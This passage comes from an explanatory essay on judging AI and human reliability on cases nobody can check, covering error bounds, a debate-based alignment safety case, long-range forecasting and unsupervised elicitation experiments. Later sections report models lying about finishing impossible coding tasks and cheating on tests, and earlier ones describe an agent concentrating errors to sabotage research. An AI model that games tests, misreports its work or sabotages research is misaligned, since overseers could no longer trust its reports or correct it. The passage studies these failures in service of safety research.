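unchecked error = Σ Q(x) · e(x) ≤ B · Σ P(x) · e(x) = B × checked error

With B = 5, a checked error rate of 1% means an unchecked rate of at most 5%. For example, suppose 80% of the checked cases are easy, 18% are medium and 2% are hard, while the unchecked cases are 40% easy, 50% medium and 10% hard. Hard cases are five times as common in the second group, so B is 5. The unchecked error rate depends on which cases the model gets wrong:

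| Where all the errors are | Error rate for that type | Checked error | Unchecked error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 1.25% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Medium cases | 5.6% | 1% | 2.8% |
| Hard cases | 50% | 1% | 5% |

An advantage of this assumption is that people can often see what the unchecked cases are like before they know the answers. But they must sort the cases by everything that affects error. If the unchecked hard cases are harder than the checked ones, the error rate for hard cases differs between the two groups, and the cap can fail.

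The cap should also allow for chance in the number of errors observed. With ten errors in 1,000 checks, the true error rate for checked cases could be as high as 1.7%, which raises the cap to about 8.5%. The cap also applies only to the average error rate across unchecked cases. For someone with a single hard case, the relevant comparison is with other hard cases, which make up only 2% of the checked ones. B is then 50, and the cap is 50% even at the observed error rate of 1%.

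If some types of unchecked case never appear among the checked ones, no finite B exists. Suppose these types make up 10% of the unchecked cases and the ratio for all other types is at most 5. The cap then rises from 5% to 15%, because every case of the new types could be wrong. This applies to the waste store if none of the firm's checks covered more than 20 years. The firm could ignore the difference in duration only if duration had no effect on error, and showing that would take evidence about the mechanism.

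### When a low average is enough

Even if the first two premises hold, a low error rate may not justify relying on the model. Suppose a model is wrong only in cases 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, at every perfect square. After a million cases it has made 1,000 errors, a rate of 0.1%. After a trillion cases it has made a million errors, a rate of one in a million. The error rate approaches zero as the number of cases grows, but the model never stops making errors.

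This pattern can occur even when a guarantee about the average over all cases holds. Guaranteeing unbiasedness for the squares alone would usually require getting the answers to those cases in time.

How much the pattern matters depends on what each error costs. An error rate of 0.1% means 1,000 mistakes in a million cases. If every mistake costs $100, the total is $100,000, or ten cents per case. If one of those mistakes is instead about the waste store, whose failure costs $1 billion, the average is about $1,000 per case at the same error rate.

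Paul Christiano proposed a condition in 2021 under which a good average is enough. As Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a setting is low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost and k the number of decisions before the system retrains. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that does what its developers intend, is then at most of order

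ρk√T

Suppose a decision can cost at most $100 and the system retrains after every 100 decisions, so ρk is $10,000. Ignoring constant factors, the loss over a million decisions is at most $10 million, or $10 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the bound falls to $1 per decision.

A perfect objective gives every decision a correct score, but if the ground truth never arrives, the system has nothing to train on and could keep losing $100 per decision forever. Small stakes alone therefore don't make unchecked cases safe. The system needs timely ground truth or a good substitute for it.

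Buhl and colleagues propose debate as the substitute. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. They hope honest answers will win because an opponent can point out the flaws in false ones. People could then score answers they couldn't have checked alone.

If debate gives the wrong result in a share ε′ of cases, the bound gains a second term:

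ρk√T + ρε′T

The first part, which comes from the wait for retraining, shrinks per decision as T grows. The second doesn't. With the same numbers and ε′ = 1%, the two parts are:

| Decisions | Loss per decision from waiting | Loss per decision from wrong scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $10 | $1 |
| 100 million | $1 | $1 |
| 10 billion | $0.10 | $1 |

Buhl and colleagues apply this to an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works for about 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection and sends back a paper. The company then resets the datacentre. Their safety case, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, makes four claims:

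1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the agent is in use.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable outcomes with an error rate of ε.

The fourth claim states more precisely the premise that a low average is good enough. To defend it, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, then ask how many bad actions, Z, the agent would need to take in one run to sabotage the research.

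Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 1% and Z is 30. If errors were independent, the agent would make 30 or more errors in about one run in five million. But an agent trying to do harm could concentrate its errors. Over 1,000 runs, an average error rate of 1% allows ten runs in which every action is bad. The claim therefore needs a limit on errors within each run. It also requires that separate runs can't coordinate, which is one reason for the resets.

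The company also puts each finished paper through several debates and uses it only if it passes them all. If a flaw has a 10% chance of getting through each of three independent debates, it gets through all three 0.1% of the time. But if the judges share a blind spot, more debates may not help.

Buhl and colleagues suggest showing that human judges are reliable by comparing the judges' decisions with known answers in fields such as mathematics. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to fields where nobody can verify the answers, so the safety case itself relies on an inference from checked cases to unchecked ones. They also don't know how to guarantee that a model has tried all the strategies that training would reward. They don't consider the argument strong with current techniques.

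In a high-stakes setting, where a few errors can cause great harm, the third and fourth claims fail because the damage may come before any retraining. One of their ideas is to debate several possible actions before the agent takes any, so that mistakes can be corrected first. The firm could similarly have other experts challenge the model's reasoning about the waste store before building it. That might expose a mistake, but the model's average error on small calculations would still be weak evidence about the decision.

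### Answers that are unsafe to obtain

Sometimes the only direct way to check an answer is to risk the disaster that the check is meant to prevent. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a drug to patients shows whether it works, but they may die if it doesn't. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the result may not apply to people.

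Griffin argues that some work on making AI more capable can get fairly direct and fairly safe feedback. Developers could train a system to make money first with a virtual trading account, then with a real one, and finally by running a company. The feedback becomes more direct at each stage, while the financial and legal risks grow gradually. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, may have no similar series of stages. Nobody can deploy a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the system. Safer sources of feedback, such as asking reviewers whether the research looks good, are subject to the training pressure that Bowkis and colleagues describe.

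Scientists usually correct their mistakes through repeated attempts. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, a substance that most 19th-century physicists thought carried light. They eventually abandoned the idea because of an experiment in 1887 and Albert Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists could be wrong about the ether for decades without serious harm, but a developer who wrongly judged a powerful AI system to be safe might release it before anyone found the mistake.

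Many tasks that seem impossible to check can be checked later. Nobody can grade a business strategy on the day it appears, but six months later some of its predictions will have come true or failed. Code that looked fine can be judged by whether it works in use. Developers can collect these delayed results and train models on them.

This is a good objection to treating every difficult judgement as permanently uncheckable, but it doesn't apply to the cases that concern Griffin most. A firm can usually survive a bad strategy and learn from it, but waiting doesn't help if the first wrong answer causes irreversible harm, or if experts still disagree years later about whether an approach to alignment is sound. Even when a useful answer arrives after six months, developers may have replaced the model it concerns, and applying the result to the new model then requires another bridging assumption.

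The disagreement also depends on how much successive models differ. A reader of Griffin's post replied that progress has so far been rapid but very continuous. If it stays that way, developers could test their methods on each model before building a slightly stronger one, and never have to rely on results from a much weaker system. Griffin names this as one of the open questions, along with how much today's alignment research will apply to superhuman systems.

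Smaller steps make each inference easier but require more inferences. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of an undetected failure, the chance of at least one is 18%. Splitting every step in two reduces this overall chance only if it cuts the risk per step by more than half.

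## Forecasts that resolve soon and forecasts that resolve late

Forecasters often answer both short-term and long-term questions about the same subject, and some forecasts from decades ago have now resolved. Forecasting is therefore one of the few fields where researchers can check whether a good record on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones. They first have to account for bias, since the questions that resolve early are not representative of the rest.

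### The first answers are not a fair sample

Take 100 questions that each ask whether an event will happen within twelve months. Suppose 30 of the events will happen, at an even pace, and a forecaster gives every one of them a 30% chance. After six months, 15 questions have resolved and all 15 answers are yes, because a question like this can't resolve to no before its deadline. The forecaster was right about the overall frequency but now looks badly wrong, while someone who said 100% every time looks perfect:

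| | Yes | No | Open | Mean squared error, always 30% | Mean squared error, always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 15 | 0 | 85 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Month 12 | 30 | 70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

The bias is reversed for questions about whether something will last. The question of whether a government will survive the year, for example, can resolve early only if the government falls.

The simplest correction is to wait until a question's deadline has passed before scoring it, even if its answer is already known. But a ten-year question then contributes nothing for ten years, even if the event happens in the first week.

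Another correction treats open questions as censored. Statisticians call a case censored when they know only that the event hadn't happened when they last looked, as with a patient who is still alive when a medical study ends. Suppose a second batch of 100 similar questions opened six months after the first, and the first batch has just reached its deadline. Across both batches, 45 of the 115 resolved questions (39%) resolved yes, which is too high.

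The standard method, named after Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, looks at each half-year separately. All 200 questions have been open for at least six months, and 30 of the events happened in that time, so 85% of the questions stayed open. Only the older batch has been through a second half-year, when 15 of its 85 remaining events happened and the other 82.4% didn't. Multiplying 85% by 82.4% gives 70% for no and 30% for yes. This assumes the newer questions will behave in their second half-year as the older ones did, which is another bridging assumption.

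To score a forecaster at month six, we also need a forecast for month six. If the forecaster said 15% by month six and 30% by month twelve, we can score the 15% at month six. If the forecaster gave only the 30%, halving it to get a month-six forecast is reasonable when the event could happen at any time, but not when it depends on a vote in December.

### AI forecasters on questions that last a few months

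The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI forecasting programs, or bots, with professional forecasters. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 tournament, in which ten professionals and a team of ten leading bots answered the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. All the questions resolved between January and May, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, down from 20 in the previous comparison a year earlier.

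Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' lead was down to 0.26 points in the summer tournament, which used questions from May to August. On a yes-or-no question, a one-point lead means giving the actual outcome a probability about 1% higher in relative terms, such as 50.5% instead of 50%.

The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but the gap and p-value imply a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so one team could still be several points better. Metaculus gave the same warning about its spring result. Choosing good bots also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 summer bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four professionals individually beat every bot.

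ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from data such as share prices and conflict statistics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. Tests of whether the systems and superforecasters were equally accurate gave p-values of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

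A new system joins ForecastBench's preliminary ranking about ten days after it submits its forecasts, and the main ranking after 50 days. Its first rankings therefore reflect only the answers available within those few weeks.

The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the AI systems are answering different questions from the ones they answered. The institute adjusts for difficulty but acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, makes the same objection in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

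It's also unclear how much the AI systems add to the market prices they can see. *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench's market scores, reports that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it. A system could therefore do well on these questions mostly by copying other people's forecasts.

### Testing forecasters on the past

Developers who don't want to wait for answers can back-test a model by limiting it to information from before some past date, then asking it about events that have happened since. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this can make a model look better than it is.

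Back-tests of forecasting models can suffer from a form of early-resolution bias. Researchers can include a question only if they know its answer, so a question whose deadline is still ahead must have resolved early. For example, a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer to "Will Queen Elizabeth II live to be 100?" is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026. In one published dataset, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early, and in another at least 10% were trivial for this kind of reason. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions that researchers could have resolved by now whatever the answer.

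Later knowledge can also leak in through a search engine. When the researchers searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the top results were about American politics. People made that association only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A model may also know about events after its official cutoff date. GPT-4o's cutoff was October 2023, but when the prompt gave a later cutoff, the model correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. The researchers note that it might have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible visit in October.

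Questions about the same period often depend on the same few events, such as an election. This can reward gambling, as in the coin example, where one of the two gamblers usually beat the honest 50% forecaster. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing over several separate periods. This is practical for three-month forecasts, but testing 25-year forecasts over even four separate periods would take a century.

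Training a model on past events in date order also creates a problem for long-range forecasting. By the time the model has to predict an event, it has already been trained on what happened just before, so it is trained only on short-range forecasts.

Paleka and colleagues argue that these flaws make scores hard to trust because a model could have benefited from them, but they haven't shown that the flaws inflated any particular result. Live tournaments avoid most of these problems, but their forecasts can't be scored until the questions resolve.

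### Does short-range skill last?

Few long-range forecasts can be scored. Many are too vague, and Open Philanthropy points out that even for precise ones, people may have stopped collecting the data needed to check them by the time they resolve.

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines some forecasts that were precise enough to check. Philip Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second group also forecast border changes and secessions. The researchers counted people as experts on a topic if they had worked or published on it.

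The next table shows the mean squared errors. The last column is for a constant forecast equal to the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic | Years | Experts | Others | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
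| | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts were better by 0.40 standard deviations across the three horizons. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to the ones that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from the others. On borders, the difference was 0.08 standard deviations and not significant.

The group that was ahead after five years was still ahead after 25, which is some evidence that an early lead lasts. This result also counts against the view that forecasting over decades is impossible. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance, and the evidence for the 25-year horizon is weaker than the table suggests.

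A 25-year forecast also covers events in its first few years. The nuclear questions had only five positive answers, all from India, Pakistan and North Korea, and four of them came within ten years of the forecast. The fifth was North Korea's test in 2006, 18 years after the 1988 forecasts, which only 13 people made. Border changes were more often late, with four of the nine coming after the tenth year, and expertise made no difference on those questions. The significance tests also treat the same country at three horizons as three separate cases.

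Rare disasters are harder still to learn from. In 1997, the experts on nuclear weapons gave nuclear war an average chance of 5% over ten years, while the others gave it 13%. The experts scored better because there was no war. Had war broken out in those ten years, their mean squared error over the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. So we can't tell from the scores which group judged the risk correctly. For the 100 years to 2097, the two groups almost agreed, at 40% and 42%.

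The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament compared short- and long-range forecasts made in 2022 by the same 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The forecasts were about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and some were for the year 2100. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025, within about three years of the forecasts.

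The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-range risks, and that none of the correlations was significant. Nobody knows yet who was right about 2100, so the institute could compare short-range accuracy only with people's opinions about long-range risks. The result therefore doesn't show that short-range skill is useless over longer periods, but it does mean that a decision-maker couldn't have settled the disagreement about long-range risks by listening to the people with the best short-range scores.

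Participants also differed little in accuracy. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, while members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Such rules can do well over three years but fail over thirty if the trend breaks.

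AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the subject experts 8.6%. But forecasters had to predict the year in which it would happen, so the question would still be open if progress had been slower. Those who expected AI to advance quickly could be proved right on this question by 2025, but those who expected slow progress could not yet be.

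The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030. The institute can then check whether the people who were most accurate over three years were also the most accurate over eight.

### Scores that don't need an outcome

Some methods avoid the wait by comparing forecasts with each other instead of with what happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's probabilities fit together logically. If P(A) is the probability the model gives to A, the checks include:

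- P(A) + P(not A) = 1
- P(A) ≤ P(B), if A implies B
- P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B)
- P(A) = P(B), if A and B are the same question in different words

If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can make at least 20 cents by selling the model two 60-cent bets, one on each party, that each pay $1 if that party wins. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues use such guaranteed profits to measure inconsistency, much as traders enforce coherence in a logical inductor. They found that models with more consistent forecasts tended to have lower squared errors on questions with known outcomes.

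That correlation may come from general ability, since a better model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. If developers trained a model to pass the checks, it could become more consistent without learning anything about the world.

Tetlock and colleagues looked for a similar link in people. They measured how far each person's longer forecasts departed from what a constant yearly risk would add up to if the years were independent. A risk of 1% a year, for example, becomes 63.4% over a century. The average departure was 8 percentage points, and expertise made no significant difference to it. A departure isn't necessarily a mistake, because the yearly risk may change.

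As with a logical inductor's prices, coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. A forecaster could invent a detailed history of the next 25 years, then give 100% to everything in it and 0% to everything else. These probabilities would be coherent because the history doesn't contradict itself.

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. One version pays people in two separate groups according to how close each person's forecast is to the other group's median. In theory, forecasters who expect the others to be careful and well informed do best by working out the right answer themselves. In an experiment with questions that resolved, this method produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring.

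But when someone knows something the others don't, the method rewards them for leaving it out of their forecast. Suppose it had scored forecasts of the Olympiad result against the superforecasters' 2.3%. A person who said 2% would have had a squared error of almost zero, and one who said 30% an error of 0.08. Against the actual result, their squared errors would have been 0.96 and 0.49, so the second forecast was much closer.

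Scoring against a market price has the same weakness. Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe how ForecastBench scored open market questions against the crowd's forecast. A system that copied the latest price would have had a perfect score on them.

Self-resolving markets are meant to score forecasts against a better standard than the current crowd's forecast. In a design that Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen published in 2023, traders give probabilities in turn, and the market has a fixed chance of closing after each forecast. Nearly all the traders are then paid according to how much closer they moved the forecast to the final one. The final trader should be the best informed, having seen all the earlier forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a trader who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too.

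The proof is about incentives and doesn't show how accurate the final forecast will be. Honesty is also not the only stable outcome, because saying 50% pays best if everyone expects the last trader to say 50%. Even if the traders are honest, the final forecast can reflect only evidence that somebody has before the market closes, which may be very little for a question about the next 50 years.

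## Experiments on language models beyond what supervisors can check

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but researchers who study language models can imitate that situation with questions they can already answer. They withhold some of the answers while training or questioning a model, then use them to score it. Within days, they can see how well a method works on cases its user couldn't have checked.

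An experiment that hides known answers can show that a method fails. If a method meant to find the truth without labels gets school arithmetic wrong, there is little reason to trust it with questions nobody can answer. Success is weaker evidence, because the method is scored only on questions that somebody was able to answer. These cases are all of one type, like the manuscripts that were easiest to formalize in Lean.

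### The early results

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of a human supervisor in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The small model labelled a set of questions, and a much larger model, the student, then trained on those labels, including the wrong ones. The researchers measured how far the student got beyond its supervisor:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − supervisor)

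Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the student 75%, but the student would have reached 80% with true labels. The student has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75% of the gap. With a supervisor at about GPT-2's level, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on standard language tasks. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

The researchers also pointed out an important difference from the real problem. Their student model had already been trained on a huge amount of text by people who could do these tasks, so the poor labels only had to bring out what it had learned from that text. Such text may not exist for tasks that no person can do.

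Two papers from 2024 tested easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model is trained on cases that supervisors can label in the hope that its behaviour carries over to harder ones. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often answered hard questions nearly as well as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues trained a model to grade solutions to easier mathematics problems, then used it to pick good solutions to harder ones.

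Later work tried to do without being given labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On one task, guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, this reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on the true labels. Five human annotators reached 60%. This experiment is closer to the real problem than most such experiments, because people were poor at the task and the true answers didn't depend on their judgement. But the human figure comes from only 100 examples, so it could be off by about 10 points.

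Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method had to fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and counted a poem as better if it contained the word "sun". Without labels, the method couldn't find this preference, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. A method of this kind can only bring out concepts already salient in the model.

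### Methods that look for truth inside a model

The opposite problem arises when something other than truth is more salient. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that earlier tests were too easy because they mostly avoided this problem and two others: training examples that are nearly all of one kind, and questions without a right answer.

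The experiments used two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, without the training that turns a model into an assistant. The models had to judge each claim without reasoning first. Both are far weaker than the best models of 2026, so the exact scores may not carry over to those models.

Some of the methods use only prompts. The prompt contains a claim, and the claim's score is the model's log-probability for "True" as the next word minus its log-probability for "False". In a version called bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, then labels more with those labels in its prompt, and so on.

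Other methods use a probe, a simple formula that reads the numbers inside the model as it processes a claim. The researchers add "True" to the claim, then "False", and record the model's internal state each time. Contrast-consistent search, which a different group led by Burns introduced in 2022, turns the two states into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. It then adjusts the probe to minimize the average of

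(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

One term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the other is small when the probe assigns a low probability to one of the two versions. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This formula doesn't refer to truth. A probe that gives 1 to every true version and 0 to every false one has zero loss, but so does a probe that gives 1 to whatever some person in the prompt believes. The loss can't separate these two probes, just as training on people's answers can't separate the direct translator from the human simulator.

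Canavan and colleagues also trained an easy-to-hard probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the harder tasks. They also tried two ways to improve on the existing methods. One combines the easy labels with contrast-consistent search. The other, ensembling, pools the scores of up to 256 probes in the hope that some track truth.

### A professor's opinion

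In the first test, the model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school arithmetic problem. The researchers picked one of the two at random and stated in the prompt that a professor favoured it. This opinion carried no information about which solution was correct, but it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. A method that is normally right 80% of the time would lose 10 points if it followed the professor in a third of cases.

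Changes that were more superficial lowered accuracy less. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their normal accuracy when one solution had unusual punctuation, and within 2 points when it was in a different tense.

One dataset contains political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Although the researchers added nothing misleading to it, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched a statement's political leaning better than its accuracy when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct. The only exceptions were some of the ensembles, and even these mostly detected toxicity in a set of online comments when the prompt asked about sexual content.

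Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods pick up whichever feature is most salient to the model. This is plausible, but their evidence that a feature is salient is mainly that the methods pick it up. Without a separate way to measure salience, a user with a new task and no labels can't tell whether the methods will pick up truth or some other feature.

### Training on mostly harmless examples

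Anyone training a detector for rare misconduct will have mostly harmless examples. The second test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran dummy malware. The methods had to rank the safe sequences above the malicious ones after training on data that was 50%, 99% or 100% safe.

When at least 99% of the training data was safe, only the easy-to-hard probe had a ranking score above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.87 with the larger Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. The imbalance couldn't affect this probe because it doesn't use that training data.

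Even a score of 0.87 would leave a lot to check, since about 1,300 of every 10,000 safe sequences would on average look more suspicious than a given malicious one. The score may also overstate performance in real use. 58% of the safe sequences contained at least one command from a weaker model and none of the malicious ones did, so a probe could recognize some safe sequences by that model's style.

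Imbalance in the training data did not always hurt the probes. On the arithmetic problems, two of the label-free probes did at least as well when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were, but much worse when all were right. Canavan and colleagues found the good result with all-wrong solutions surprising, since their method should remove most of the information about truth when all the examples have the same label.

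### Political questions and arithmetic

The third test mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect, such as a view on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones, and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers compared how widely the two sets of scores spread:

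relative confidence = ½ Var(arithmetic) / Var(both together)

The mixture is half opinions and half arithmetic. The measure is 100% if every opinion gets the average arithmetic score, and 50% if the opinion scores have the same distribution as the arithmetic scores.

Several methods ranked arithmetic solutions well, with scores above 0.8, but none of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. Even at 60%, the scores for opinions would be 82% as spread out as those for arithmetic, if both sets had the same average. So a user who trusted only confident verdicts, as in selective evaluation, would accept many verdicts on questions that have no answer.

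A low figure doesn't always mean overconfidence. If a method gives all the opinions the same extreme score, it has separated politics from arithmetic, and the distance between the two groups lowers the figure. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the label-free methods did this, but that bootstrapping was overconfident and ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

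### Failures that nobody would notice

No method did well on all three tests. Pooling probes and adding easy labels helped only some of the time. Pooling by agreement is unreliable when most probes track the professor's opinion, because their consensus will track it too.

The researchers also gave some methods help that a real user wouldn't have. A label-free probe can separate true claims from false ones without showing which group is which, so Canavan and colleagues chose whichever direction gave the better score. They chose which layer of the model to read by how well contrast-consistent search did on the ordinary arithmetic problems. Both choices require known answers, and the results could have been worse without them.

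Their main warning is about uses where no such answers exist, such as detecting when AI models break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. If a system built for this detected something else instead, its failure "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically". Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't reveal the problem, because they lack the features that cause it.

The study does not show that every method would fail. It left out methods that retrain the whole model, including weak-to-strong training, and its mixture of arithmetic and politics is artificial. It also did not test models that deliberately interfere with attempts to read them, and such interference could make the problem worse.

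### Tasks that can't be done honestly

All these methods try to get true answers out of a model, but the model's behaviour can also change as tasks get harder. Developers test the extreme case with coding tasks that are impossible to complete as specified. They know in advance that any report of success is false, so they can measure dishonesty without judging the work.

The two results that Bowkis and colleagues cite come from such tests. One is in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which reports tests of the model before its release. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deception in Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour. Those tests differ from the coding task in more than difficulty, but their results alone would have suggested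 that the model never lies.

The other result comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat the tests on 45% of impossible tasks. A blog post, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, gives the rates for five models, with and without a prompt telling them not to cheat:

| Model | No special prompt | Told not to cheat | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | 32.5 |
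| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% | 20 |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | 17.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% | 12.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | 7.5 |

All these figures are multiples of 2.5 points, so each may come from as few as 40 attempts. The margin of error on 45% would then be about 15 points, which is too wide to rank the models by how often they cheat without a special prompt. The fall from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is unlikely to be due to chance, so the cheating rate depends on the instructions as well as the difficulty of the task.

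Newer models don't necessarily behave worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was much less likely than any earlier model to leave flaws in code unreported. It also reports that the model tended to reason about how its work would be graded, although this seemed to affect its behaviour only modestly.

Cheating rates on impossible tasks are weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something users would strongly object to in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. This figure covers a different model and a broader kind of misconduct, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates on impossible tasks, but the two could be consistent. If one task in 200 is impossible and a model cheats on 45% of those and no others, it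 cheats on 0.23% of all tasks. The low average would then hide a high rate on the tasks where an honest model would have to admit failure.

Cheating can also distort measurements. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at either 11 or 270 hours of human work, depending on how METR counted cheating.

### When two models disagree

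A second model can flag some mistakes without any labels, as in Gorbett and Jana's work on confident errors. Their measure, cross-model perplexity, uses the probability pₜ that the second model gives each successive piece of the first model's answer. For an answer with T pieces,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ )

The perplexity is 2 if every piece has a probability of 50%, and 100 if every piece has a probability of 1%. In the paper's example, one model confidently answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The second model gives "1942" a low probability, which flags the mistake.

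This works very well for some pairs of models. On a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen-7B's perplexity on OLMo-7B's answers was higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one 90% of the time. OLMo-7B's own uncertainty did no better than chance. The second model didn't need to be much stronger than the first, since the gap in ability had almost no relation to how well the method worked on this test.

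On trivia questions that came with a text to read, the method could do worse than simply using the answering model's own perplexity. When Qwen-7B read answers from a small Llama model, its perplexity was higher for a wrong answer than for a correct one 69% of the time, compared with 81% for the Llama model's own perplexity. The selected results for arithmetic problems were between 65% and 70%. A user without labels could not directly tell which kind of task they had.

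Disagreement also can't reveal mistakes that both models make. Suppose two models answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and disagree on 100. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those 100, so together they have made at least 100 mistakes. On the other 900, they could both be right every time or both wrong every time. If we assume that their errors are independent and equally common, each is wrong about 5.3% of the time and they share only about three mistakes, but these estimates depend almost entirely on that bridging assumption.

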